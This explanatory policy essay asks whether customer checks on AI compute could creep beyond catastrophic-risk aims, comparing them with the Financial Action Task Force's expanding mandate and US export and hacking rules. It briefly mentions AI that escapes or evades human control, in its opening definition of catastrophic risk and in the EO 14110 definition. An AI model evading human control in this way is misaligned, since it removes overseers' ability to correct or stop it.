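# Would Customer Checks on AI Compute Spread Beyond Catastrophic Risk?

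## What are customer checks on AI compute, and what are they meant to prevent?

Customer checks on AI compute require companies that sell or rent out the processing power behind artificial intelligence, known as "compute", to find out who their customers are. A developer can buy compute as chips or rent it by the hour from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centres. The checks follow the pattern of know-your-customer (KYC) rules in banking, which require a bank to identify a client before opening an account, keep records, and report suspicious activity to the authorities.

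Much of the argument for customer checks on compute rests on catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm from highly capable AI, for instance if it helps people make biological weapons or escapes human control. Governments also have other reasons to want the same information. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the United States has required licences since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. To comply, an operator must find out who its customers are and who owns them. The rule applies whether a Chinese company rents the chips to recommend videos or to design pathogens. This raises the question of whether checks introduced to prevent catastrophe would later be used to police ordinary hacking, copyright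 infringement, disinformation or political speech.

### Why a few sellers make a convenient point of control

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm, but a chip is a physical object that can do only so much work at a time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the consequences. Large AI projects are hard to hide because they fill buildings with thousands of chips. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Whoever holds the chips can deny a user access. Regulators can count the chips and measure what they can do, and very few firms make them.

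Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. All of them except Meta rent some of it out, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud companies. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad. Chip design is also concentrated. Epoch AI attributes the large majority of the world's AI compute to chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. A rule that applies to a few American companies would therefore cover most of the supply.

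Renting also gives a government a finer instrument than selling. An exporter cannot call back a chip that has left the country. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any hour, and it already knows how much each customer uses because it bills by the chip-hour. (The trade name for renting out servers and storage on which customers run their own software is infrastructure as a service, or IaaS.)

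The same facts make compute a convenient way to pursue other aims. Much of what people do now depends on computers. Sastry and colleagues warned that monitoring computation could expose private and commercially sensitive activity, and that central control over it would be a form of political power. They saw no sign that compute providers were using their position for political ends, but they did not rule it out.

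### How know-your-customer checks work

In the United States the duties on banks come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act and the USA PATRIOT Act. Reduced to its steps, the procedure runs like this:

1. The bank identifies the client. For a company this includes its beneficial owners, the people who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25%.
2. It verifies what the client has told it, for example against official documents or registers.
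3. It keeps the records.
4. It monitors the account, and looks harder at clients it judges to be riskier.
5. It reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a branch of the US Treasury, along with any cash dealings above $10,000 in a day.
6. It refuses or closes the account if the checks fail or the law forbids the business.

Identification, verification and record-keeping produce a file on a named person or company, which is then used for monitoring, reporting and refusal. Nothing in the file is specific to money laundering. A home address and a passport number are as useful to a tax inspector as to a drugs investigator, and only the law determines which of them may see the file.

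### Egan and Heim's proposal of 2023

The fullest early design for customer checks on compute came from Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) asked the US government to make cloud companies vet their largest customers. Microsoft had already called for something similar, but later writers cite Egan and Heim's version. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), for example, credits them when it describes the mechanism.

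The main limit on the scheme is a compute threshold. Checks would begin at roughly the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so only a handful of projects would reach the threshold. Government and industry would review it regularly, lowering it if better algorithms made dangerous models cheaper to train and raising it if society learned to cope with them.

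A customer's compute use is the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the seconds of use. If a customer rents 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, the chips perform 10^19 a second in total and reach 10^26 operations after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The 10^26 figure was the reporting threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which his successor revoked. Egan and Heim gave no number, but they suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, or days 58 and 93 in this example. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Developers use two to four times as much compute on a project as the final training run consumes, so at the same threshold, a rule that counts rented hours applies to smaller models than a rule that counts only the final run's operations.

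Above the threshold, a provider would collect the company's proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and board. For key personnel and beneficial owners, it would record dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. It would also record a broad statement of what the compute was for and check the information against registers. It would watch for unexpected jumps in use and share information with other providers to catch customers who split their orders. The government could order the provider to pause or end a customer's service.

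Providers would also report "high-risk" customers to government, and the paper suggests seven grounds for doing so. Three are appearances on US sanctions or export-control lists. The others are strong links to a "country of concern", unclear sources of funding, a home country on an international money-laundering blacklist, and a request for far more compute than current leading models need. Only the last concerns the AI project itself, so the list would serve a sanctions office about as well as an AI safety regulator.

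Egan and Heim limited monitoring to what a provider already knows from billing and setup, such as the type of chip, the hours used and how the chips are networked. The provider would not look inside the customer's work. This protects privacy, but a provider that sees only this much cannot tell a weapons project from a chatbot, and Egan and Heim conceded that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. A regulator can use the checks to decide whom to question. Later proposals have called for more detailed records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that the cloud provider log all access and usage patterns against each user's identity and that regulators inspect the logs.

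Customer checks on AI compute are modeled on those in banking, which also show how such checks can fail. American regulators barely enforced the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and banks largely ignored its reporting duties until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Customers learned to break large cash deposits into small ones, a practice known as structuring, and AI developers could similarly spread a project over several accounts or clouds. Egan and Heim therefore wanted real penalties and fraud detection from the start. They also cited an estimate that financial checks cost $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022, but argued that a high threshold would spare compute providers comparable costs.

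### What the authors wanted the checks for

Egan and Heim hoped to catch harms early that a future model might cause or assist: automated cyberattacks, bioweapon design by people without expertise, persuasive fake content, and AI behaving harmfully in ways nobody expected. They also mentioned election interference. Cyber offence and disinformation were therefore concerns from the beginning, but as things that a very large model might make possible. The scheme had no way to find a particular fraudster or propagandist who rents a few chips.

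The scheme also had aims other than safety, and the paper's first argument for it is about export controls. The United States had barred the sale of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese firms could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and KYC would show who was doing so. The paper also argues that the scheme would help the government learn about the industry, check whether AI companies were keeping their voluntary safety promises, and gain leverage over other countries' AI standards. An executive order from January 2021 had called for identity checks on customers of every IaaS provider, in order to fight hacking. The paper suggests merging the two schemes, with light checks for everyone and heavy ones above the threshold. It calls the result a "flexible foundation" and says providers could also enforce the safety promises if Congress later made them binding.

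The US government's draft rule of January 2024 had a similar mix of aims. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) found that it targeted foreign hacking, evasion of chip controls, and the broader safety of advanced AI. Any spread of customer checks on compute would therefore start from aims that already go beyond catastrophic risk.

### Three ways for a rule to widen

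Rules can widen in purpose, in who must comply, or in how people use the records. Calder Speech, an invented example, is a twelve-person Dublin firm that makes dictation software for hospitals and rents 200 chips from an American cloud provider. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, Calder would need almost 16 years to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. The provider knows Calder's email address and card number, and no know-your-customer (KYC) rule applies to the firm.

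Suppose that regulators, worried about small but dangerous models, lower the threshold a thousandfold. Calder crosses the new threshold within a week and has to hand over its directors' home addresses and identity numbers. The purpose is still to prevent mass harm, but more customers must comply. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) makes a real proposal of this type. US rules then in preparation covered foreign customers, and the paper suggests adding domestic customers who use compute at the scale of the most advanced models.

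Next the legislature gives the checks an additional purpose, protecting musicians and authors. To renew its contract, Calder must declare that it holds licences for the recordings it trains its software on, and the provider must refuse customers who cannot make that declaration.

Finally, a tax office investigating one of Calder's directors over a private debt asks the cloud provider for the file and gets it. The records are now used more widely, though no statute has changed and Calder fills in no new form. This change is the hardest of the three to see from outside, and Calder may never find out about it.

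Coverage can also grow without any change to the rules. If Calder doubled its rental every year, it would pass the original threshold early in its fifth year. Egan and Heim expected the checks to cover more developers as training runs grew. Sastry and colleagues gave the sceptic's version, that a threshold which looks high today may eventually cover a sizeable part of the industry.

### Function creep and open extension

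Critics of surveillance call this function creep, though they often use the term loosely. Koops (2021), in *The Concept of Function Creep*, defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The word "imperceptibly" is important because Koops distinguishes creep from ordinary innovation by people's failure to acknowledge that the change needs discussion.

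In practice, a new use of compute checks is an extension if somebody with authority openly made a fresh decision that it was justified, and creep if nobody did. If legislators heard from firms like Calder at hearings on the copyright duty and then voted for it, they extended the law. The tax office's request is creep unless lawmakers had at some point considered such requests and allowed them. The drifting threshold is also creep unless the regular reviews actually take place. Egan and Heim's remark that KYC could later enforce other AI rules does not settle the matter in advance, because it is a forecast in a research paper and not a legislature's decision. Extension and creep both count as spread, and both have to be judged on their merits, but creep has the further fault that the new use was never openly debated.

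An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems because the capacity to take on new functions is one of their core features. KYC files fit that description well, since many agencies could use a verified identity. Whether agencies get it depends on the law. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which designs a way to trace AI agents back to their owners, similarly concludes that requiring legal process restrains tracing under its system only while the list of acceptable legal grounds stays short, and that no technical design can keep it short.

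In finance, customer checks have come to serve more purposes over time. The G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight the laundering of money from drugs and other crime, and it now sets the world's anti-money-laundering standards. Its mandate has since expanded to cover the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction, according to FATF's own *Financial Action Task Force – Thirty Years*. Egan and Heim cited FATF as the model for a future international body on compute.

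## How and why did the Financial Action Task Force's purposes grow?

FATF does not supervise banks itself; officials from its member governments agree on standards, called Recommendations, and each government then writes them into its own law. A new purpose therefore starts as a few lines of text and reaches a bank's customers some years later, as an extra form or a delayed payment. FATF's original task was to tackle drug money, and between 1989 and 2012 its members added organised crime, terrorism, corruption, weapons of mass destruction and tax. They mostly did so openly, and often because the G7 governments had asked, but they seldom found out first whether customer checks had achieved the earlier purposes.

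An invented customer, Kramer Freight, makes the steps easier to compare. It is a shipping agent in Rotterdam that has used the same Dutch bank since 1985 and has never broken the law. At first, the bank knows little more than the firm's name, address and director's signature.

### From drug money to other serious crimes

The United States pushed for the task force. *Evolving Phenomenon* (Börekci Şahan, 2025) recounts that the United States, which in 1986 became the first country to make money laundering a crime, proposed a special task force on the drug trade at the G7's Toronto summit in June 1988. Börekci Şahan, who once led Turkey's delegation to FATF, based the history on all of FATF's annual reports.

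The G7 leaders took up the idea in Paris in July 1989. Their declaration, published by the American Presidency Project, listed eight measures under the heading "Drug Issues", with the task force last. Its job was to assess what governments had already done to keep launderers out of the banks, consider further steps, and report by April 1990. The Los Angeles Times treated it as a side matter. *Summit Stresses Ecological Threat* reported that the environment took up 10 of the communiqué's 22 pages, and described the task force as a way to attack the financing of drug trafficking.

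The leaders' sentence setting out the task refers to "money laundering" in general, and only the heading and the preceding paragraph tie the work to drugs.

The task force produced its Forty Recommendations within the year. Finance ministers endorsed them in May 1990, and the G7 leaders in July. They called on governments to make laundering drug money a crime, and on banks to identify customers from official documents, refuse anonymous accounts, keep records for at least five years and look closely at unusual transactions. Banks could report customers they suspected, but the standard did not yet require them to. Kramer's bank now asks for the company's registration and the director's passport, and files the copies.

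No dramatic event prompted the next expansion. FATF's members found that in some countries most laundered money came from crimes other than drug trafficking. In 1994 they agreed to pursue the proceeds of other serious crimes as well, and G7 leaders, meeting in Naples, called for anti-laundering measures against transnational organised crime. Money laundering always involves the proceeds of another crime, which lawyers call the predicate offence, so FATF could widen its purpose by widening the range of predicate offences. According to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Combating Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, a 1996 revision extended the Recommendations from drug trafficking to all crimes.

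In the same revision, members also made it compulsory to report suspicious transactions, as 19 of them had already done at home by 1994, and applied some of the financial rules to businesses outside finance. The purposes and the number of firms that had to comply therefore grew at the same time. If Kramer's bank notices payments that look like customs fraud, it must now report them, even though nobody suspects Kramer of involvement with drugs.

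Another revision in 2003 went further on both counts. FATF asked countries to cover "the widest range of predicate offences", according to the text reproduced in the Norwegian government's *The Forty Recommendations*. It also required them to have strong measures for identifying beneficial owners. Kramer belongs to a family holding company, so the bank has to find out which family members control it.

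Tax crime took much longer to become one of FATF's purposes. In May 1998 the G7 finance ministers encouraged countries to use their anti-laundering systems against tax-related crime, and the G7 agreed to gather intelligence through those systems for tax cases. They wanted to use records that banks already kept and reports they already sent, and asked for no new customer checks. FATF did not add tax crimes to its list of predicate offences until 2012.

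### Terrorist financing

On 6 October 2001, less than four weeks after the attacks of 11 September, the G7 finance ministers asked FATF to write standards against the financing of terrorism. At an extraordinary session in Washington on 29 and 30 October, FATF expanded its mission beyond money laundering, and its members agreed on eight Special Recommendations (OECD, 2001).

Much of what FATF recommended on terrorist financing already existed elsewhere. The United Nations had a convention on the subject from 1999, which few countries had joined, and on 28 September 2001 the Security Council ordered states to do many of the things that FATF would recommend a month later. FATF contributed a working routine for inspecting countries. Its members had been filling in questionnaires and receiving visits from each other's experts for about a decade.

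The old checks suited terrorist financing less well than they had suited FATF's earlier purposes. Launderers try to make dirty money look clean, but someone who pays for an attack may start with a small amount of clean money. FATF puts the cost of planning the September 2001 attacks at about $500,000. Staff who look for large deposits of doubtful origin will probably miss such payments. FATF therefore added duties. Banks had to freeze the assets of listed terrorists, report suspicions of terrorist financing, and send the payer's details with each wire transfer. When Kramer pays a haulier in Karachi, the bank now sends Kramer's name and account number with the money and checks the haulier's name against a list. If the haulier has the same name as a listed person, the bank holds the payment.

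FATF can point to cases where the new powers helped. In 2014 Russian authorities used financial intelligence to break up a scheme that recruited and raised money for terrorists, and froze more than 200 electronic wallets, bank cards and accounts. In March 2019 Sweden convicted four people who had sent money to the Islamic State. FATF also says the Swedish convictions prevented a future attack, but convictions for sending money can't show that.

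### Weapons, corruption and tax

Proliferation finance is money that helps states or groups acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. FATF took it on in response to Iran and North Korea, and began issuing guidance on the subject almost a year before its mandate covered it. In June and October 2007 it published guidance on how banks and governments should carry out the financial sanctions that Security Council resolutions already imposed on weapons programmes. In February 2008 the G7 finance ministers, worried about transactions with Iran, asked FATF to renew its mandate to cover proliferation finance. It did so in April, and the revised mandate also gave it the task of responding to emerging threats, even those outside its core work. FATF's members wrote proliferation finance into the Recommendations in February 2012, and ministers approved a new mandate on 20 April 2012.

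Banks then had to freeze the assets of people and companies that the Security Council had listed over weapons programmes. This matters more for a shipping agent like Kramer than for a bakery, because Kramer arranges cargoes of machine parts and its bank may now ask who is receiving them. The standard requires the bank to act only against those listed, but a cautious bank will want to know whether a buyer is a front for one of them.

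The 2012 revision also answered a request from the G20, the group of large economies that took over much of the G7's role after the financial crisis. At Pittsburgh in September 2009, G20 leaders asked FATF to help detect the proceeds of corruption. FATF wrote an information note in 2010 and a report in 2011, then strengthened the relevant Recommendations in 2012. The same revision added tax crimes to the list. Suppose Kramer's invoices start to pass through a company on a low-tax island. Before the revision, Kramer's bank could treat this as a matter between Kramer and the tax office. Now the bank must report its suspicion if it suspects a tax crime.

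After 2012, FATF expanded mostly by requiring more kinds of businesses to comply. It reported on the risks of virtual currencies in 2014, issued guidance on the exchanges that convert them into ordinary money, and in 2018 amended its standards to cover virtual assets as a class.

### A temporary body for thirty years

FATF's members did all of this under fixed-term mandates. The first lasted a year. The G7 reconvened the task force for a second year, and in 1991 the members decided to continue for five more, with a review halfway. Oxford Public International Law's *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (2015), a legal commentary on the 2012 text, groups the years up to 1994 into one term and counts five terms before the mandate became open-ended.

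| Term of the mandate | New purposes during the term |
|---|---|
| 1989–1994 | Drug money only |
| 1994–1999 | Other serious crimes (agreed 1994, in the standards 1996) |
| 1999–2004 | Terrorist financing (2001) |
| 2004–2012 | Emerging threats (2008); proliferation finance, corruption and tax crimes (February 2012) |
| 2012–2020 | No new main purpose; virtual assets in the standards (2018) |
| 2020 onwards | No expiry date |

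The Task Force usually added purposes without waiting for its mandate to be renewed. It took on terrorist financing in the middle of a term and added proliferation finance to its standards two months before ministers renewed the mandate. Members extended the mandate and widened the task in the same decision only in 1994.

Each expansion of FATF's purposes could also help to lengthen its next term. In May 2004 ministers gave FATF an eight-year term, up from five. The Bahamas Financial Services Board's *FATF Renews Mandate* reports that the organisation justified the longer term by citing the stability it would bring and a remit that had widened to include terrorist financing. Members kept the option of a review partway through the term, and that review led to the 2008 change that let FATF respond to emerging threats.

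On 12 April 2019, ministers made the mandate open-ended, with effect from 2020. In FATF's *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2019), they explained that the temporary forum had become "a sustained public and political commitment". They promised to meet every two years from 2022 to take stock.

Those meetings have set new priorities but no new limit. In April 2024 the ministers' list of current threats included fraud, tax evasion, environmental crime, cybercrime and online child sexual exploitation. In February 2026 FATF's members approved priorities for 2026 to 2028 and a report on stablecoins, which are crypto-tokens whose value follows an ordinary currency (FATF, 2026). On 17 April 2026 ministers agreed to focus on fraud and on matching the strictness of the rules to the size of the risk (*Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force*, 2026). Fraud is hardly a new purpose,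 because the standards have covered its proceeds since the 1990s, but ministers have now made it a leading priority, which they could do without reopening the mandate.

### Why new purposes were easy to add

By 1996 Kramer's bank had a verified identity on file, five years of records and a channel for reporting suspicions. FATF could make the system cover another crime just by extending the range of predicate offences, because bank staff would look for the same signs, such as payments that do not fit the customer's business, whether the crime was heroin trafficking or embezzlement. The additions of 2001 and 2012 took more work because the bank also had to check names against a list, but it could use the file it already had.

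Building a new institution would have taken governments longer than adding a purpose to FATF. FATF has no treaty, and its members chose in 1991 to keep it informal so that they could adapt quickly. They could add a purpose at an ordinary meeting, without negotiating or ratifying anything. According to FATF's own history, the international community gave it the task of combating terrorist financing because of its record against money laundering. The people who made these decisions also did not bear the expense. Banks paid for most of the checking, and FATF's secretariat had only about 50 staff in 2019, up from three.

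Crises explain how quickly FATF added new purposes better than they explain which purposes it added. FATF took six years to move beyond drugs, with no crisis behind the change, and fourteen to act fully on tax. After the attacks of September 2001, it took seven weeks to add terrorist financing. After the financial crisis, the G20 asked in September 2009 for a public list of high-risk countries and had it by February 2010. But the US government had been pressing others to treat dirty money as a shared security problem since the 1980s, and the G7 had already widened the subject to organised crime and tax. In a crisis, governments that wanted a new purpose faced few objections.

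FATF also consults less when it acts quickly. It spent nearly three years on its 2012 revision and heard from banks, other businesses and civil society. FATF produced the 2001 Special Recommendations in a two-day session three weeks after the request. According to Börekci Şahan, the United States pressed other members more aggressively after the attacks than before.

Loose wording explains only part of how FATF's purposes grew. In the 2012 mandate, ministers gave FATF the objective of fighting money laundering, terrorist financing and "other related threats" to the world's financial system. Almost any profitable crime can count as such a threat. But FATF made its largest changes, the moves to serious crimes in 1996 and to terrorism in 2001, without that phrase. The phrase was more useful later, when officials took up subjects that nobody had listed.

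In 2019, ministers dropped "other related threats" from the objectives in FATF's mandate. They kept "other threats to the integrity of the financial system" in the list of tasks and changed the 2012 wording "significant new threats" to "significant new and emerging threats and risks". They also kept a clause that lets members agree on new tasks if the tasks fit the framework of the mandate and FATF has something particular to add. The members themselves judge whether a task meets these conditions. The 2012 mandate makes FATF accountable to the ministers of its member governments, but Oxford Public International Law noted in 2015 that ministers had never rejected a document FATF adopted.

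These changes mattered to Kramer because governments were not free to ignore the Recommendations, even though they are not legally binding. Peer review put pressure on governments to follow them. In 1991 France, Sweden and the United Kingdom volunteered to let experts from other members examine their systems, and by 1993 nearly all members had made it a crime to launder drug money. In its 1999–2000 term FATF turned to non-members. It drew up 25 criteria for identifying countries that failed to co-operate, named 15 jurisdictions with serious failings, and called for special attention to any business with people from them. Being listed can slow payments and raise the cost of credit for all of a country's companies, so many governments prefer to change their laws. When FATF examined in 2015 whether nearly 200 jurisdictions punished terrorist financing and could freeze terrorist assets, 96 of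 them passed new legislation.

As a result, a decision by a few governments reached almost all of them. FATF had 38 members in 2019, two of them regional organisations, but its standards applied across a network of 205 jurisdictions. The International Monetary Fund made assessments against the standards part of its core work in 2004, and the Security Council urged all states to follow them in 2005. Börekci Şahan, who led Turkey's delegation to FATF, writes that the United States and the G7 dominated its meetings at other members' expense. This judgement may have been influenced by Turkey's place on FATF's list of countries under increased monitoring from 2021 to 2024, but Börekci Şahan's account of the G7's requests agrees with FATF's own publications.

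Peer review also gives governments a reason to defend a purpose once it exists, because they can use it against rivals. At the October 2026 meeting, 25 years after ministers added terrorist financing to the agenda, India complained that Pakistan had failed to act against Masood Azhar, according to Hindustan Times' *FATF chief* (2026). Azhar heads the militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed, and the UN has designated him a terrorist. FATF's chief replied that Pakistan was taking measures.

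Some banks then went further than the rules required and dropped whole groups of customers, a practice known as de-risking. A regulator can fine a bank heavily for keeping one criminal customer, while the bank gains little from keeping a thousand harmless ones with small balances. FATF's history warns against de-risking and mentions charities that suddenly lose their accounts. It argues that properly assessing each customer's risk should prevent this. That may be right, but a bank that is unsure what the law requires will find it easier to close the account. If Kramer ships mostly to countries that worry the bank's lawyers, closing the account costs less than checking every cargo. Each purpose that governments add to the rules gives the bank something else it might overlook.

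### What the checks achieved, and what they cost

For two decades FATF mainly assessed whether countries had passed the right laws. Its third round of reviews, in the 2000s, showed that many had taken what FATF calls a tick-box approach. In some countries, authorities could not use the reports banks sent them. In others, supervisors did not check whether banks identified owners or kept records. By then, members had already added other serious crimes and terrorism to FATF's purposes. FATF began assessing results only with a method it adopted in 2013, a year after the last big addition.

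The periodic reviews of FATF's mandate gave members no reason to drop a purpose, because both unfinished work and success were treated as reasons to continue or expand. In the 1993 and 1994 review, members agreed unanimously that the work was far from complete, so they extended it until 1999. In 2001, governments gave FATF a larger job because it had done well.

FATF reports that Spain obtained eight times as many convictions for money laundering in 2015 as in 2002 and seized almost 18 times as much money. It also reports that the amount Austria's treasury received from such cases rose eightfold. These figures show that police and prosecutors became busier, but not that criminals laundered less, since convictions can rise because enforcement has improved or because there is more crime to find. FATF also chose these two countries, so they are weak evidence about the other 200.

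The sceptical evidence is more general. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime brings together banks, public authorities, technology companies and charities, most of which want the system to work. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), the coalition's record of its October summit in Vilnius, puts compliance spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which is consistent with the estimate of $274.1 billion for 2022 that Egan and Heim cited in their proposal for compute. Recorded confiscation remains small, and the preventive effect "goes unmeasured".

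In 1998 Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund, said that a consensus estimate of money laundering would be 2 to 5 percent of the world's output. In 2022, when world output was about $100 trillion, that share would have been $2 trillion to $5 trillion, and compliance would have cost roughly 5 to 14 cents for each dollar laundered. Whether the checks are worth that cost depends on how much more people would launder without them, which nobody knows. The small sums that governments confiscate do not prove that the checks fail, because the statistics don't count criminals who never open an account because the bank would ask questions. Governments therefore added purposes to a system whose main benefit they had never measured.

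The ministers have been frank about the shortfall. In their April 2024 declaration, as FATF summarised it, they wanted further efforts on supervision, company ownership, prosecuting money laundering and confiscating its proceeds. Most of these were part of the task governments gave FATF in its first years.

### Was it mission creep?

Tom Keatinge directed the centre for financial crime at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. In *Mission creep and a credibility crisis*, Keatinge (2019) wrote that what began as a task force on drug money in American banks "has experienced extreme mission creep". As evidence, he cites FATF's addition of terrorism and proliferation, and its reports on subjects from human trafficking to the abuse of charities. He also counts the decision to assess results as further mission creep, though "seemingly logical", because it replaced a fairly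 objective test with a matter of opinion that governments could lobby over.

The phrase is harsher than the rest of the essay, in which Keatinge calls FATF's effect on the world's anti-laundering rules generally positive. His main complaint is favouritism. In early 2019, none of the 13 countries on FATF's list of problem countries was a FATF member. Denmark, a member, was not listed even though its largest bank was at the centre of a laundering scandal and FATF inspectors had found the country's defences badly co-ordinated in 2017. FATF has since listed members, including Turkey, which weakens this complaint. Keatinge's broader worry is that powerful states can more easily influence a body with more purposes and more discretion, and this does not depend on the complaint about favouritism.

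FATF replies that its standards must change because criminals change their methods. It says that every addition followed a visible threat and that governments approved each one. The record supports most of this. Terrorism and North Korea's weapons programme were real threats, and the requests came from elected governments and the Security Council. Participants at the Vilnius summit gave FATF a further argument when they described a single criminal service economy that serves fraudsters, drug traffickers and sanctions evaders. If the same people move money for all of them, checks limited to drug money would miss most of the business and might not work well even against drugs.

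FATF's move into terrorist financing was not function creep in Koops's sense, because finance ministers asked for it in a published plan, FATF announced it, and the change was obvious. Proliferation finance comes closer, since FATF issued guidance in 2007, before it received the mandate in 2008. But that guidance was public and helped states meet duties they already had. The clearest function creep was among banks, which closed accounts that no government had told them to close.

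Decisions made openly can still leave most people without a say. Officials from a few dozen governments settled the standards by consensus, and parliaments elsewhere received a finished text and risked being listed if they declined it. Their votes made the new purposes lawful but seldom reflected a free judgement about whether those purposes were worth having. The legal changes that 96 countries made after the 2015 review are therefore hard to read as independent endorsements.

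Börekci Şahan admires FATF and credits its flexibility for its success in setting standards, but warns that FATF may lose sight of its basic work against illicit finance as its mandate moves towards global security. The ministers' 2024 list of unfinished work gives that warning some support. The warning differs from Keatinge's complaint and is perhaps more serious for anybody who values FATF's original purpose, because it holds even if every addition to the mandate was justified and openly decided.

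## What purposes have compute customer checks served so far?

FATF began with one purpose and added others over three decades. US checks on compute customers, by contrast, have had several purposes from early on. Catastrophic risk has influenced them least, although it features heavily in researchers' case for the checks. President Trump ordered identity checks in January 2021 to catch hackers, and President Biden extended them to the training of large AI models in 2023. The checks that took effect in November 2026 serve export controls aimed mainly at China. Bills focused on catastrophic risk never became law.

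### Identity checks against hackers

On 19 January 2021, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep records on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, later explained the reasons in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Foreign hackers were renting American servers to steal data, spy and attack critical infrastructure, then moving to new servers before investigators caught up. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were, so investigators could fail to identify them even with a court order.

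A hacker can do all this from one cheap server, so a compute threshold like the one Egan and Heim proposed would have been useless, and the order did not contain one.

When the Commerce Department asked for comments in September 2021, it received 21. Some commenters doubted that identity checks would work, because skilled hackers know how to get past them. Many others urged Commerce to go further and help American law enforcement get data held by the companies that register internet domain names. That data had become harder to obtain since the European Union's data protection law took effect. Commerce instead kept domain registration outside its definition of IaaS, reasoning that a registrar rents out no processing, storage or network. Commenters were therefore pressing to use the new checks for a related problem more than two years before Commerce had drafted them.

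### Large AI models join the hacking rule

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 introduced concerns about catastrophic risk. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that does well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control. Companies developing such models had to report on their own training and safety tests to the government, so this part of the order needed no customer checks.

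Biden's reporting requirement for cloud providers focused on hacking. Providers would have had to report any foreign person who rented compute to train a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The definition built around catastrophic risk helped decide which models counted, but the stated reason for reporting them was still cyber. Read literally, the requirement would not have covered a foreign model that was good at designing pathogens but no use to a hacker. In practice, Commerce would probably have used a training compute threshold, which would have covered both kinds of model.

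On 29 January 2024, BIS published a proposed rule joining the two orders. In BIS's press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), the department compared the checks to KYC rules in other industries, which it said deal with risks such as fraud, theft and terrorist financing.

The proposal had two layers. The identity checks applied to accounts of any size, including free trials. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to obtain:

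- the customer's name and address, and the places from which it would use the service;
- how it paid, down to the credit card number or cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access;
- for companies, the same kind of information about their beneficial owners.

BIS left out national identity numbers, which Egan and Heim had wanted, because commenters persuaded it that verifying them would be very burdensome and unnecessary. The provider would keep the file for at least two years after the account closed or was last used, so that law enforcement could request it. The provider would also certify its procedures to Commerce every year and report how often it had failed to verify someone.

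Only foreign customers had to prove their identity, but a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking everyone. So BIS required providers to collect basic information from all prospective customers, and asked for comments on whether providers should later delete the data of those who turned out to be American.

Calder Speech, the invented Dublin dictation firm with 200 rented chips, would have had to fill in these forms in 2024. The identity checks were meant to catch hackers, so they covered foreign customers renting servers, and no threshold would have exempted Calder.

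The other layer covered training runs. A provider would have to report a foreign customer's run within 15 days of knowing, or having reason to believe, that the run could produce a model of the listed kind. The report would repeat the identity data and add the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, how the customer protected its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and any thefts of weights or source code in the past four years. BIS could then ask for more about any "activities or risks" that concerned it on national security grounds, a much broader category than hacking.

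BIS gave examples of what would be reportable. One is an American company's investment in a foreign company, paid partly in cloud credits, when the American company has reason to think the foreign one will use the credits for such a model. Another is a modest training job that unexpectedly produces a more capable model halfway through.

Under the BIS rule, Commerce would set the technical test for these models in separate interpretive notices and revise them as technology changed, so it could have moved the compute threshold without writing a new rule. The definition of a worrying model covered uses ranging from finding software flaws to generating disinformation.

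The Secretary of Commerce would also gain two "special measures". If a significant number of people in a country sold or used American cloud services for hacking, the Secretary could bar or restrict accounts for customers located there. The Secretary could do the same to a particular foreign person who sold or used the services for hacking. Either measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary published a reason to extend it. Under a country-wide measure, Calder could lose its servers because of what other people in Ireland had done.

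Both orders rested on an emergency-powers law, which set the penalties. A company that broke the rule could owe $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Anyone who broke it wilfully could face a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

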